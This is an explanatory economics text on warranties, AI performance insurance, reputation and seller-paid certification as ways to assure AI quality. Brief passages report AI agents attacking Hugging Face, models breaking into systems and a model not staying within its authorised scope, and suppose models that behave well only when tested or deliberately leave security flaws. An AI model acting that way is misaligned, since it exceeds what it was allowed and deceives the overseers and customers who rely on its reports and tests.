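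A car buyer who infers reliability from a long warranty may therefore be wrong. How much he loses depends on how much the warranty covers. If the maker repairs every fault and lends him a car meanwhile, he loses little, as in Grossman's model, but he bears part of the loss from the car's low quality if he must pay for towing and take days off work.

### A guarantee is only as good as the guarantor

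If buyers trust a full money-back guarantee, they should stop caring about the seller's reputation. Roberts (2011), in *Can Warranties Substitute for Reputations?*, tested this in an online market for used tractors whose operator promised buyers their money back. The guarantee did not replace reputation in determining a tractor's price or its chance of selling. Roberts thought the most likely reasons were that buyers responded slowly to the guarantee and doubted they would get their money back if a seller cheated them.

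The results were different for warranties on individual cars. Che, Katayama and colleagues (2020), in *Warranty, Seller Reputation, and Buyer Experience*, collected data on about 10,400 used-car auctions on eBay. To separate the effect of a warranty from the quality of the seller, they compared listings with and without a warranty by the same seller, for the same type of car at a similar starting price. Buyers paid more for cars with warranties, but the premium was smaller for sellers with better reputations. For private sellers, it fell by 0.15 percentage points for each 1% rise in the seller's feedback score. The premium was also smaller when the seller was a professional dealer or the buyer was more experienced.

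So a warranty can partly replace a reputation, at least for sellers who have not had much chance to build one. Perhaps the tractor market differed because its guarantee came with every eligible sale, so buyers learned nothing about a particular seller from it. It is unclear from the eBay result whether buyers treated the warranty as a signal, because some of the cars still had cover from the manufacturer, which is worth paying for whatever the buyer thinks of the seller.

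In two studies by Purohit and Srivastava (2001), people judging a product ignored its warranty if both the manufacturer and the retailer had poor reputations. They took the warranty into account if the retailer had a good reputation, even when the manufacturer's was poor. A new AI company with no record faces a similar difficulty, and several insurers now offer to back such companies' promises.

### Insuring an AI model's accuracy

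Munich Re, a large German company that mainly insures other insurers, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018. Its *aiSure* describes policies for vendors and for firms that use AI. A vendor can promise its customers a level of accuracy, and Munich Re pays the compensation if the model falls short. The policies are meant for frequent small losses that add up, not for rare disasters.

In February 2026 Mosaic, a Bermuda-based insurer, began selling cover of this kind with Munich Re's help. The policy covers up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars, according to *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers* (Mixides, 2026). It pays when measurements show that the model has missed its agreed standard, so claims can be settled quickly without proof of negligence. Breakdowns, data breaches and careless deployment are left to other insurance.

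The vendor and its customer agree on the standard, and the insurer writes it into the policy. The Royal Gazette's *Insurers begin covering AI mistakes as adoption spreads* gives three examples from Dennis Bertram, who runs Mosaic's AI underwriting. A model might have to value properties to within 10% of the sale price, find 95% of defects in a factory, or catch at least 98% of fraudulent transactions. Before offering cover, the insurer needs past predictions and their outcomes to judge whether the promise is realistic.

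Outcomes are easy to observe for some of these tasks and not for others. Anyone can compare a valuation with the eventual sale price. Fraud is harder to measure because some of it is never discovered. Suppose a model catches 940 of 1,000 fraudulent payments, or 94%, when the promised rate was 98%. If customers notice only 10 of the 60 it missed, its measured catch rate will be 940 out of 950, or almost 99%, and the insurer will owe nothing.

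A system that finds 95% of defects on average will, by chance, find fewer than that in about 40% of batches of 200 defects. A policy that paid out for each of these shortfalls would be expensive even when the model was working exactly as promised, so the parties need to measure accuracy over many cases or set the trigger somewhat below the expected rate.

The insurer covers only unexpected errors. *Insuring AI*, a presentation by Prosiegel, a Munich Re underwriter, compares a model's many predictions to a portfolio of insurance policies, in which some losses are normal and the insurer covers the excess. A customer promised 95% accuracy still bears the cost of errors in the other 5% of predictions. Because the warranty is partial, he still has to care about how much accuracy the vendor promises, but he can worry less about whether the vendor is telling the truth.

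Munich Re also examines models before insuring them, which addresses Grossman's concern about insurers that don't know the quality of sellers. According to Prosiegel, it reviews how the vendor prepared its data, trained the model and monitors it, and how the model's results vary over time, between groups of cases and under stress. If the insurer charges less for the more reliable model, good vendors can afford promises that bad ones can't. A customer can benefit without understanding the tests, because the insurer loses money if it misjudges a model.

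Past results are a guide only if the work stays the same. Prosiegel describes two ways it can change. A model may receive cases unlike those it was trained on, for example if a lender that trained it on city flats starts lending on farms. Or the right answer for the same case may change, as when house prices fall. Either change can make thousands of predictions wrong in the same direction. Munich Re similarly says that AI errors are systematic and will continue until someone corrects them.

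Firms can also insure models they built for themselves. In an example from Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions*, a bank replaces its property valuers with a model and fears lending too much on overvalued homes. The policy pays if the model makes a mistake that a human valuer would not have made. This trigger is less exact than a fixed error rate, because the parties have to agree on what a human would have done.

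### Warranties for chatbots and agents

Armilla sells a warranty, backed by insurers including Chaucer Group and Greenlight Re, that pays out if a vendor's product misses a threshold in its contract. Armilla's *Protecting AI Solution Developers with Guaranteed Performance* gives examples including a contract-review tool, a legal research chatbot and an assistant for a bank's financial advisers. These are Armilla's own accounts of how the warranty helped win customers, so they are evidence of demand for it but not of how readily it pays out.

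Thresholds are also harder to write for these products than for fraud detection. A client can count how often a legal chatbot invents a case, if it pays a lawyer to check. For the bank's assistant, the warranty also backed promises about how well it would resist attempts to make it ignore its safeguards or reveal sensitive data. How often those attempts succeed depends on how hard people try. A model that resists 99% of a fixed set of test attacks might fail every time against a new one, and an attacker will keep using whatever works. The parties can agree on a test, but a model can pass it and still be unsafe in use.

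The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, combines testing with insurance more formally. Its standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, covers areas such as security, reliability and data protection. An auditor checks a vendor's controls, and testers try to provoke failures such as invented facts or leaked data. Insurers can use the results to decide whether to cover the agent and how much to charge.

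Critics say AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it helps set the standard and profits from selling insurance to companies that meet it. A stricter standard could cost it customers. AIUC replies that insurance gives it a reason to be strict, since an insurer has to pay when an unsafe agent it covers fails. An ordinary auditor has usually been paid before the failure happens.

That is a good reply if the people who set the standard bear the losses. It is weaker if a company earns a commission on each policy while another insurer pays the claims, or if the policy excludes the failures that people worry about most. An insurer that covers only invented facts, up to a million dollars, has little financial reason to test for anything worse. Buyers of a certificate need to know which tests the agent passed, what the policy covers and who pays the claims.

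### What developers disclaim and insurers exclude

Most users of general-purpose models get nothing like these warranties. Under its consumer terms of December 2024, for example, OpenAI supplied its services "as is" and limited its liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A user who lost $50,000 by acting on a wrong answer could recover very little under those terms.

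In Grossman's model, buyers would take the refusal of a full warranty as a sign that the developer expected its product to fail. That conclusion is less secure here because the model's assumptions don't hold, and a developer with a very good AI system might refuse too. Users influence the result through their instructions and decide whether to check the answer. Grossman also assumes that the seller knows how much a failure will cost the buyer, but a developer doesn't know whether a wrong answer will affect a birthday poem or a drug trial. A customer who pays $20 a month would take more than 200 years to cover one loss of $50,000.

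Developers do make narrower promises. In 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers, and pay any damages, if someone sued them for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, provided that they had used its safeguards. Other developers made similar promises. Everyone can observe a lawsuit, and the developer knows more than the customer about the risk because it knows what went into the training data. The condition about safeguards excludes customers who carelessly fail to use them.

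Some insurers have meanwhile tried to avoid AI losses. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management cover, which applied to almost any use of AI. Prosiegel had warned of "silent AI", unforeseen AI losses that may fall under policies written without AI in mind. An exclusion removes that uncertainty for the insurer, but the customer then bears any such losses.

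These exclusions and the new AI policies are compatible. An insurer can estimate one fraud detector's error rate from its records, but total claims are much harder to estimate when hundreds of customers depend on the same model and an update could make it worse for all of them at once. If 100 vendors that relied on one model each held $15 million of cover, a single flaw could cost their insurers $1.5 billion. Signing up more vendors would not spread this risk unless they used different models.

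### Liability that a seller can't disclaim

Product liability law works like a warranty that sellers must give. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defects even if they were not careless, and a contract can't remove that liability. The directive covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

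The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. But courts can order a manufacturer to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult and the claimant shows that it is likely to exist. These powers help when the cause of the harm is disputed, a case where private warranties often fail. The manufacturer also remains responsible for defects it introduces through later updates.

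The directive is far from a full warranty, however. It entitles individuals to compensation for death, injury, property damage and data loss, but not for purely financial losses or for harm to property or data used for professional purposes, so a company whose model sorts invoices badly gets nothing. A manufacturer can also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. AI developers may often rely on it, because nobody anticipates some of their models' flaws.

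A compulsory warranty doesn't help buyers recognise a good seller, since every seller has to give one. But it makes sellers of bad products pay for more of the harm they cause, which drove out the bad seller in the worked example. Unlike an ordinary warranty, it can also compensate people who never bought the product. Wehrt would limit compulsory full warranties to failures that only the seller can influence, because full warranties make buyers careless. The directive partly deals with this carelessness by allowing courts to reduce compensation if the injured person was also at fault.

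### Which AI failures could trigger a payment?

A warranty needs a trigger, an event that both sides and a court can recognise and that obliges someone to pay.

| Failure | Possible trigger | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Too many errors on a routine task | The measured error rate exceeds an agreed level | Some errors may never come to light |
| Copyright infringement | Someone sues the customer | One ruling may affect every customer |
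| Invented facts in a legal or medical document | An expert checks the sources | The user should perhaps have checked too |
| A leak of private data | The data appear where they should not | Several systems may have held the data |
| A rare, severe accident | Injury or damage | The cause may be unclear and the loss too large |
| Hidden sabotage or deception by a model | An investigator discovers it | It may stay hidden until the warranty has expired |

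Failures of the first kind have the best triggers, and Munich Re and Mosaic describe them most precisely. The customer has a stream of similar cases, learns the right answers soon afterwards and loses a modest amount from each mistake. Triggers for invented facts are almost as good if someone checks a random sample of documents, since that gives an error rate without checking them all.

Severe accidents are hard to insure, even though they are easy to notice. OpenAI took a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. No ordinary warranty would have covered the damage, because the victim was not the customer in a sale. After a large enough accident, the developer may go out of business before it can pay.

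A warranty has an advantage over a test when failures appear only in use. A model that behaves well because it recognises a test may mislead the insurer that sets the premium, but if it later misses its agreed accuracy on real work, the customer still gets paid. The insurer then has a reason to find out why its tests were wrong. Claims won't alert the insurer to behaviour that the customer never notices, such as a security flaw that a model deliberately leaves in a program. A warranty against such a flaw would pay only if someone looked for it and could show where it came from.

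## When does the prospect of future sales protect quality, and does it discipline AI developers?

Customers who can't prove in court that a product was bad can still refuse to buy from the same seller again. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked whether this threat alone can keep sellers honest when courts enforce no promises about quality. They were thinking of qualities a judge would find hard to measure, such as the taste of a hamburger. They concluded that the threat works only if sellers make enough profit on each sale to want to keep their customers. A seller that was only covering its costs would lose nothing by driving customers away, even if every cheated customer warned all the others.

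### The price that keeps a seller honest

Suppose a good version of a product costs 10 to make and a bad version costs 4. Buyers can't tell them apart before paying, but if a seller delivers the bad version, everyone learns of it one period later and never trusts that seller again. The interest rate is 5% per period. If competition drives the price of the good version down to 10, an honest seller earns nothing, now or later, while a seller who delivers the bad version earns 6 before anyone finds out. Buyers who understand this won't pay 10, so nobody makes the good version.

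Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, derived how far the price must exceed the cost. The steps appear in an earlier version, Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*. Let $p$ be the price, $c_H$ and $c_L$ the unit costs of high and low quality, and $r$ the interest rate per period. An honest seller earns $p - c_H$ in this period and in every later one, while a cheat earns $p - c_L$ once and then leaves the market. Honesty pays if

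$$\frac{1+r}{r}\,(p-c_H) \;\ge\; p-c_L, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p \;\ge\; c_H + r\,(c_H-c_L).$$

In the example, the price must be at least 10.30. At that price, cheating saves the seller 6 once but costs 0.30 in every later period, and at 5% interest that lost income is worth 6 today. Klein and Leffler call the extra 0.30 "protection money" that buyers pay for honest treatment. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who observed in 1776 that goldsmiths earned more than equally skilled workers because customers trusted them with precious metal.

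Buyers also have to refuse prices that are too low to deter cheating. A seller who offers the good version for 10.10 would gain by cheating, so a sensible buyer goes elsewhere.

In Shapiro's model, the extra 0.30 per sale doesn't attract new firms because it only repays, with normal interest, what they lose on their first sale. A newcomer has no reputation, so it can charge only 4 for its first unit even if it makes the good version at a cost of 10, and it loses 6. Klein and Leffler instead expect firms to spend the extra money on things that become worthless if customers leave, such as an expensive sign, a carpet cut to fit one shop, or advertising. An advertisement can reassure buyers even if it contains no information about the product, because it shows that the firm has money at stake.

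Rasmusen (1989) points out in *Product Quality with Information Dissemination and Switching Costs* that low quality is always a possible outcome too. If buyers expect the bad version and will pay only 4, a seller has no reason to make a better one.

### When cheating takes longer to discover

The premium is small in the example because buyers discover cheating quickly. If a seller who cheats can make 20 sales before anyone notices, $(1+r)^{20}-1$ replaces $r$ in the formula. If the seller has only a 1% chance of being caught each period, $r/0.01$ replaces $r$.

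| When buyers find out | Rate that replaces $r$ | Lowest price that keeps the seller honest |
|---|---|---|
| One period later | 5% | 10.30 |
| At the next purchase, ten years later, with interest of 5% a year | 63% | 13.77 |
| After 20 periods | 165% | 19.92 |
| With a 1% chance in each period | 500% | 40.00 |

A buyer who values the good version at 30 would gain from buying it for less. But if cheating has a 1% chance of exposure, a seller will cheat even at a price of 30, so the buyer can't get the good version at all. Klein and Leffler accept that the premium needed to prevent cheating may exceed what the extra quality is worth to buyers. This problem arises when failures are rare, because most customers of a careless seller never see one.

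Shapiro shows that a minimum quality standard reduces the premium. If the law bans the version that costs 4 to make, and the worst legal version costs 7, a seller who cheats saves only 3 instead of 6. The price needed to deter cheating falls from 10.30 to 10.15 when buyers find out at once, and from 40 to 25 when the chance of exposure is 1%. Regulation can therefore lower the price for buyers who want high quality, although buyers who preferred the cheapest version can no longer get it.

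The price needed to keep the seller honest also depends on the seller's own future. If its sales grow by 3% per period, it has more to lose, and a price of about 10.12 is enough. If it has a 10% chance of closing after each period for unrelated reasons, the price must be 11. If buyers know which period will be its last, no price works. The seller will certainly cheat in that period, so buyers won't trust it in the period before, and so on back to the start. Klein and Leffler note that this argument needs a known final date, and that a premium can still work if buyers know only that the firm will close some day.

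### Why good reputations wear out

The discussion so far has assumed that a bad product eventually reveals a dishonest seller. Usually, though, careful sellers also have failures, and careless ones often go undetected. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that under such conditions a seller cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that goes against its short-run interest.

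In their model, customers think the seller may be one of two types. A committed seller always takes care, and an ordinary one takes care only when that is profitable. The results customers see depend partly on luck. If careful work fails 5% of the time and careless work 20%, like the sound and poor cars earlier, one failure multiplies the odds that the seller is careless by four. Customers who thought the two types equally likely will then think there is a 20% chance that the seller is careful, while those who were 99.9% sure the seller was careful will still be 99.6% sure.

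A seller with an excellent reputation can therefore cut corners now and then with almost no harm to that reputation, and an ordinary seller will. If the seller were careless every time, customers who saw every result would need about 50 sales, on average, to go from 99.9% confidence in the seller to 50%. Occasional carelessness takes longer to detect, but Cripps and colleagues show that customers almost certainly learn the truth eventually.

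Being careful every time doesn't solve the problem for an ordinary seller, either. If customers expected the seller to always take care, they would blame every failure on bad luck and think no less of the seller. The seller would then have no reason to take care.

This result concerns the long run. Early on, possibly for years, a patient seller can do very well by behaving like a committed one. The proof also assumes that the seller's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggest that lasting reputations depend on something that keeps renewing customers' doubts, such as the possibility that the firm has new owners. Customers who remain unsure keep watching for failures, which gives the seller a reason to keep preventing them.

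Reputation also rewards good work only after a delay. Shapiro (1982), in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation*, shows that this delay leads a seller who must choose one permanent level of quality to choose a lower one than it would if buyers could see quality immediately.

### Starting again under a new name

Klein and Leffler assume that a firm caught cheating can't return to the industry under another name. If it could, and buyers trusted new names immediately, it would be able to sell the bad version for 10.30 under a different name every period and earn 6.30 each time, compared with 0.30 for an honest seller.

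Buyers can prevent this by distrusting newcomers. If they pay a new seller only 4 for its first unit, a seller that cheated and wants to restore its reputation has to lose 6 on a good product, exactly the amount it saved by cheating. Honest newcomers have to take the same loss, and those that can't afford it stay out of the market, even if their products are good.

### Reputation on eBay

On the auction site eBay, buyers and sellers can rate each other as positive, neutral or negative after a sale. Sellers with better ratings often get higher prices, but they may also write better descriptions or sell better goods. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, removed these differences by working with an established dealer in vintage postcards. The dealer prepared matched pairs of lots and sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, under his usual name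 and the other under a new one. Buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more for the lots sold under the established name.

That is direct evidence of a premium for reputation. It doesn't show whether 8.1% is enough to keep a seller honest, which depends on how much he could save by cheating and how soon buyers would notice.

Whether buyers punished sellers for bad behaviour was less clear. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared new sellers with and without one or two negative ratings and found no effect on what buyers would pay. Buyers may already have distrusted new sellers so much that a complaint made little difference. They may also have missed the complaints, because eBay then showed only the number of positive ratings minus the number of negative ones unless a buyer clicked to see more. The 15 earlier studies that Resnick and colleagues reviewed had mixed results for both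 positive and negative ratings. In one, a third negative rating cut the price of collectible coins by 11%, while others found that negative ratings had no effect on price.

Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual sellers over time and found a much larger response. Sales grew by 5% a week before a seller's first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. Over ten weeks, the first rate would raise sales by 63% and the second would cut them by 57%. Further negative ratings had much less effect on sales, but they arrived 25% faster than the first. An earlier version of the study explains this with a model in which a seller makes less effort once its record is no longer clean. Some other problem, such as an illness or a bad supplier, may instead have caused both the complaints and the fall in sales.

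Sellers with low ratings were also more likely to leave eBay, and sellers received more complaints than usual just before they left. This pattern fits sellers who plan to quit and exploit their good name first, but a business that is failing for other reasons may also serve its last customers badly. The earlier version mentions that sellers who leave may come back under a new identity.

Ratings lose much of their value if nearly all of them are good. Resnick and Zeckhauser found in an earlier study that about half of buyers left feedback and that only 1% of sellers' ratings were negative. Buyers may be polite or hope for a good rating in return. *Reputation Inflation*, by Filippas, Horton and Golden, describes how this can get worse over time. People don't want to harm the person they are rating, so they give an above-average score, which raises the average until an ordinary good score looks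 like a complaint.

Sellers can also manufacture a good record. Cabral and Hortacsu found signs that some eBay sellers first collected praise as buyers, since eBay added together a member's ratings from both roles. Other sellers pay for reviews or write their own. In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied reviews that Yelp had flagged as suspicious and concluded that restaurants were more likely to cheat when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones. Newcomers and sellers in trouble therefore have the most to gain from fraud, and buyers need honest information about these sellers most.

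### An experiment with dishonest repairs

eBay buyers can at least look at the postcard when it arrives. Dulleck and Kerschbamer, together with Matthias Sutter, tested whether reputation also works for credence goods. In their experiment, 936 students played the parts of sellers and customers for 16 rounds. Each customer had a problem that needed either a small repair or a big one, with equal probability, and only the seller knew which. A small repair cost the seller 2 and a big one 6. A customer gained 10 if the repair solved the problem and nothing if it didn't, and either way had to pay.

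The experimenters varied four conditions. Under liability, the seller had to do a repair that solved the problem. Under verifiability, the customer could see which repair the seller had done, so the seller couldn't charge for a big repair after doing a small one. With reputation, customers could recognise sellers they had dealt with before, and with competition, they could choose among four sellers after seeing their prices. The table shows the share of the possible gains from trade that each market achieved.

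| | No safeguard | Verifiability | Liability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reputation nor competition | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
| Reputation and competition | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

Liability made far more difference than anything else. In theory, verifiability should have worked just as well, because a seller that charges 6 for a small repair and 10 for a big one earns 4 either way and has no reason to cheat. But sellers rarely chose such prices. They most often charged 6 and 8, which earned them 4 on a small repair and only 2 on a big one. So even when customers could see what the seller had done, 60% of those who needed a big repair got a small one that didn't work.

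Without liability or verifiability, reputation alone made customers more willing to trade and reduced overcharging, but it didn't reduce the number of useless repairs. The rise in efficiency from 18% to 27% was not statistically significant.

Adding competition to reputation brought in even more customers, but 64% of those who needed a big repair still got a small one. Low prices help explain why. Customers in this market paid 5.80 on average, which is less than a big repair costs the seller, so a seller at that price loses money by doing the work properly. Buyers in Klein and Leffler's model would have refused such a low price, but these buyers accepted it, so there was no price premium to reward honesty.

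This was a hard test for reputation, because customers knew only their own past dealings, met a given seller in about one round out of four when there was no competition, and, like the sellers, knew when the game would end. Standard theory predicts that reputation alone will achieve nothing in those conditions. The test was much easier for liability, because the rules of the game prevented sellers from leaving a problem unsolved, and no real court is so reliable. Dulleck and Kerschbamer also mention experiments by Steffen Huck and his colleagues with experience goods, where reputation improved quality and competition improved it further. In their own table, the most encouraging result for reputation is 46%, when it was combined with competition and verifiability. So reputation may help when customers can see what the seller did for them.

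### What carries an AI developer's reputation?

In some respects, reputation seems well suited to disciplining AI developers. Customers pay monthly or for each use, so they can leave quickly. If they discovered cheating within a month, the premium in the first example would be only about 0.02 on a cost of 10, at an interest rate of 5% a year. Sales are also growing fast, which gives developers more to protect. The threat of losing customers should be a strong reason to maintain qualities that they notice in daily use, such as whether a program written by the model runs.

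But the product keeps changing. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) counted 17 changes of leader among AI models between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median time at the top of about seven weeks. A firm that gives a leading model 100 tasks every working day will give it 3,500 tasks in seven weeks. If the model makes a disastrous mistake once in 10,000 tasks, the firm has a 70% chance of seeing none in that time. A thousand such firms would see about 350 of these mistakes between them, but few firms publish their failures, and by the time someone had collected the reports, many of the firms might have moved to a newer model.

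A developer's name lasts longer than any of its models, so reputation has to attach to the name, as it does for a company that sells both ovens and refrigerators under one brand. Buyers can use that reputation to judge habits that persist from one model to the next, such as how thoroughly the developer tests before release or how quickly it fixes reported faults. It is a less reliable guide to properties that appear unpredictably in training, because a careful record with the last four models is only indirect evidence about the fifth.

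Replacing models rapidly also has an advantage, if Cripps and colleagues are right about why reputations fade. Customers who have used one model for years may stop paying attention, whereas a new model gives them a reason to test again and take early failures seriously. A developer then can't rely on its past reputation for long. This works only if failures are common enough to show up in the first few weeks.

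Short leads also make cutting corners more tempting. A developer often saves time by lowering quality, for example by skipping an extra seven weeks of safety testing. If the typical lead lasts seven weeks, running those tests could use up the developer's entire time at the top. In Klein and Leffler's terms, the gain from cheating is large and immediate, while the loss comes only if the tests would have found something and customers later connect the failure with the missing tests.

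Smaller vendors can escape a bad reputation more easily. A company that sells a chatbot built on someone else's model can close and reopen under another name at little cost, and its customers may not know whose model they are using. Klein and Leffler note that when buyers can't tell firms apart, a bad product harms every firm in the industry, and the firm that sold it bears only part of the damage. A customer whose AI agent deletes the wrong files may decide not to trust any agent, including those from careful developers.

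### Changes behind an unchanged name

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can change it without telling anyone. It might alter the hidden instructions that accompany every request, add a safety filter, or use a compressed version that costs less to run. Some of these changes improve the product, but a developer can also win customers with an expensive model and then serve them a cheaper one under the same name, which is the kind of cheating that reputation has to deter.

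Customers would find it hard to notice a small drop in a model's quality. Suppose its accuracy falls from 95% to 93%. A customer who checks 200 answers before the drop and 200 after should expect about 10 errors and then about 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet the model is making 40% more errors, which would matter to a business that relies on it. Unless an outsider can prove which model a developer is serving, the developer can easily dismiss complaints about such a drop.

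A drop in an AI model's quality can take weeks to detect, even when nobody is trying to hide it. In *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic reported that three faults in its systems had intermittently made its Claude models' answers worse in August and early September 2025. In the worst hour, one fault affected 16% of requests to one model. Users had complained, but Anthropic at first struggled to separate their reports from the normal variation in feedback, and its own tests had missed the problem. Anthropic denied ever lowering quality because of high demand, and nothing in the episode suggests otherwise. Still, if a developer needs weeks to find a fault in its own system, a customer with a few hundred answers has little chance of noticing a modest, deliberate cut in quality.

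### Did customers leave after the incidents of 2026?

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a serious and public failure of control, which Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI did. If reputation disciplines AI developers, OpenAI should have lost some customers, but the available figures show no sign of this. In August, The Business Times reported in *ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO* that the company's annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was more than $40 billion. By late September it was near $70 billion, according to Axios in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*.

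The second figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two may not measure the same thing. Even if both are right, they don't show what revenue would have been without the attack. A company whose sales grow by 7% a month instead of 10% because of a scandal has lost customers, but its revenue still rises. That is why Cabral and Hortacsu looked at the change in each seller's growth rate. OpenAI also began selling a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, at the start of September, and any gain from it could hide a loss from the attack.

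Customers may have had no better alternative. Anthropic disclosed break-ins by its own models at the end of July, so a customer who wanted a developer with a clean record had fewer choices among the leading companies. Switching also takes time for a business that has built its software around one model or signed a year-long contract.

Many customers may not have minded, because the agents attacked another company, and a business that uses a model to summarise documents got the same quality of summaries in August as in June. But customers who worried that an agent might do the same inside their own networks had a selfish reason to object, and that fear could still affect sales of agents more than sales of chatbots.

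Researchers can't answer the question with total revenue, so a better test would follow customers who can switch between developers in minutes, such as software firms that choose a model for each request. Researchers could compare OpenAI's share of these customers' requests in the weeks before and after the disclosure, and do the same for Anthropic.

### The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. The model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in the company's own tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). An agent with that fault might change files that its user had only asked it to read.

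This looks like the behaviour that Klein and Leffler's theory predicts. Buyers could not have seen the fault before paying, so OpenAI could have sold the model anyway. Some customers would later have found agents exceeding their instructions, and they would have known OpenAI was to blame. By waiting, OpenAI gave up October sales to protect later ones.

But the sacrifice may have been small. GPT-6 Astra was only a few weeks old and still near the top of the rankings, so customers who couldn't buy its successor could keep paying for the existing model. Holding back a product is much more expensive for a developer that has fallen behind.

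OpenAI also had reasons that had little to do with customers. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, was investigating the leading AI companies, and a senator had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. A second accident could have brought lawsuits, new laws or both. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation* that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from investors, who may worry about a disaster that customers would forgive. Or the people in charge may have thought the release was dangerous and wrong. Klein and Leffler assume that managers place no value on honesty for its own sake, which simplifies their model but rules out this explanation.

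Any of these motives could lead a developer to cancel a release, so a single cancellation doesn't show which of them mattered. The threat of losing customers would be a more convincing explanation if a developer had held back a profitable model when no regulator was watching and no recent accident had hurt its reputation. But outsiders would rarely hear about such a case, because a developer can drop a faulty model before announcing it, and then customers don't know about the restraint and can't reward it.

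## When can a certifier paid by the seller be believed?

Under seller-pays certification, the seller chooses and pays the certifier. Accountants, most bond-rating agencies and the laboratories that test electrical goods work this way. This is convenient because the seller wants the certificate and has the product at hand. But the certifier may earn the most by reporting very little or, if it is dishonest, by lying.

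### A certificate that tells buyers nothing

*Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) studies what a monopoly certifier would choose to reveal about the sellers it examines. Suppose quality is evenly spread from 0 to 100, buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth, examinations cost nothing, and sellers have no other way to prove their quality. If the certifier reported exact quality for a fee of $p$, only sellers with quality above $2p$ would pay it, as in the earlier example where proof cost 10. The most profitable fee would be 25, which half the sellers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of 12.50 per seller in the market.

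The certifier can earn almost four times as much by announcing only which sellers it has certified. Suppose it charges 49, and buyers assume that any seller without a certificate has quality 0. Then every seller applies, even the worst, because a certified product sells for the average quality, 50, which leaves the seller 1 after the fee. Buyers learn nothing and pay what they would have paid without a certifier, while nearly all the sellers' income goes to the certifier.

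In the box of apples example, sellers had to reveal their quality because buyers distrusted those who stayed silent. Here sellers can avoid that distrust only by paying the certifier, so the certifier profits from the distrust. If buyers assumed uncertified products were of average quality, nobody would pay 49 for the certificate.

Lizzeri shows that, in general, a monopolist certifier reveals only whether quality is above some minimum standard. In the example, every product meets it. If quality ran from −20 to 100 because some products did harm, the certifier would reject the harmful ones. It could then charge the remaining sellers almost 50 and earn about 41.70 per seller in the market, compared with 40 if it accepted everyone.

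Lizzeri also shows that competition between certifiers can lead to full reporting. Suppose a rival offers to report exact quality for 10. A seller of quality 100 keeps 90 by switching to the rival but only 1 by staying, so the best sellers leave and unraveling begins. If competition also pushes the rival's fee towards zero, almost every seller gets an exact report. This works only if the rival reports honestly and buyers know the difference between the two certificates.

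A monopoly certifier has more reason to reveal quality when sellers decide how good to make their products, because a certificate that every seller receives gives none of them a reason to improve. *Strategic certification and provision of quality* (2001), by Albano and Lizzeri, finds that the certifier then raises quality, but not to the level it would reach if buyers were fully informed, partly because of the certifier's fee. Suppose a good product is worth 100 and a bad one nothing, and a seller must spend $50e^2$ to make a good product with probability $e$. A seller who kept the whole 100 would choose $e = 1$. If the certifier takes 50 of it, which is its most profitable fee, the seller chooses $e = 0.5$.

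### How large a bribe can a certifier refuse?

Lizzeri's certifier reveals little but doesn't lie. According to *Intermediaries Revisited*, legal scholars usually assert that concern for reputation makes regular certifiers almost infallible, though they have paid little attention to how certification markets work outside credit rating. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, works out when that confidence is justified. Capture means that the certifier takes a payment for a favourable report.

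As with repeated sales, a certifier that buyers catch lying loses its future business, so it refuses any bribe worth less than that business. If it makes a profit of 2 per period and the interest rate is 5%, its future profits are worth $2/0.05 = 40$ today. It will therefore refuse a bribe of less than 40 on top of the current fee and accept a larger one.

That calculation assumes that buyers always discover a false certificate, as they do in Strausz's model once they have used the product. If they discovered it only one time in ten, a bribe of just over 4 would be enough. The threat is weaker still for credence goods.

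A certifier can also cheat by skipping the work. Strausz mentions a German laboratory that performed about 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, which led the government to recall the meat of 26,000 cattle in January 2002. He attributes the unreliable testing mainly to the laboratory's wish to cut costs.

The size of the bribe depends on how much a poor seller would gain from a false certificate. Return to quality evenly spread from 0 to 100, with exact reports for a fee of $p$ and examinations that cost nothing. Uncertified products then sell for $p$, so a seller with one would pay up to $100 - p$ for a false report of 100. The certifier refuses if

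$$\frac{p}{r}\left(1-\frac{2p}{100}\right) \;\ge\; 100-p,$$

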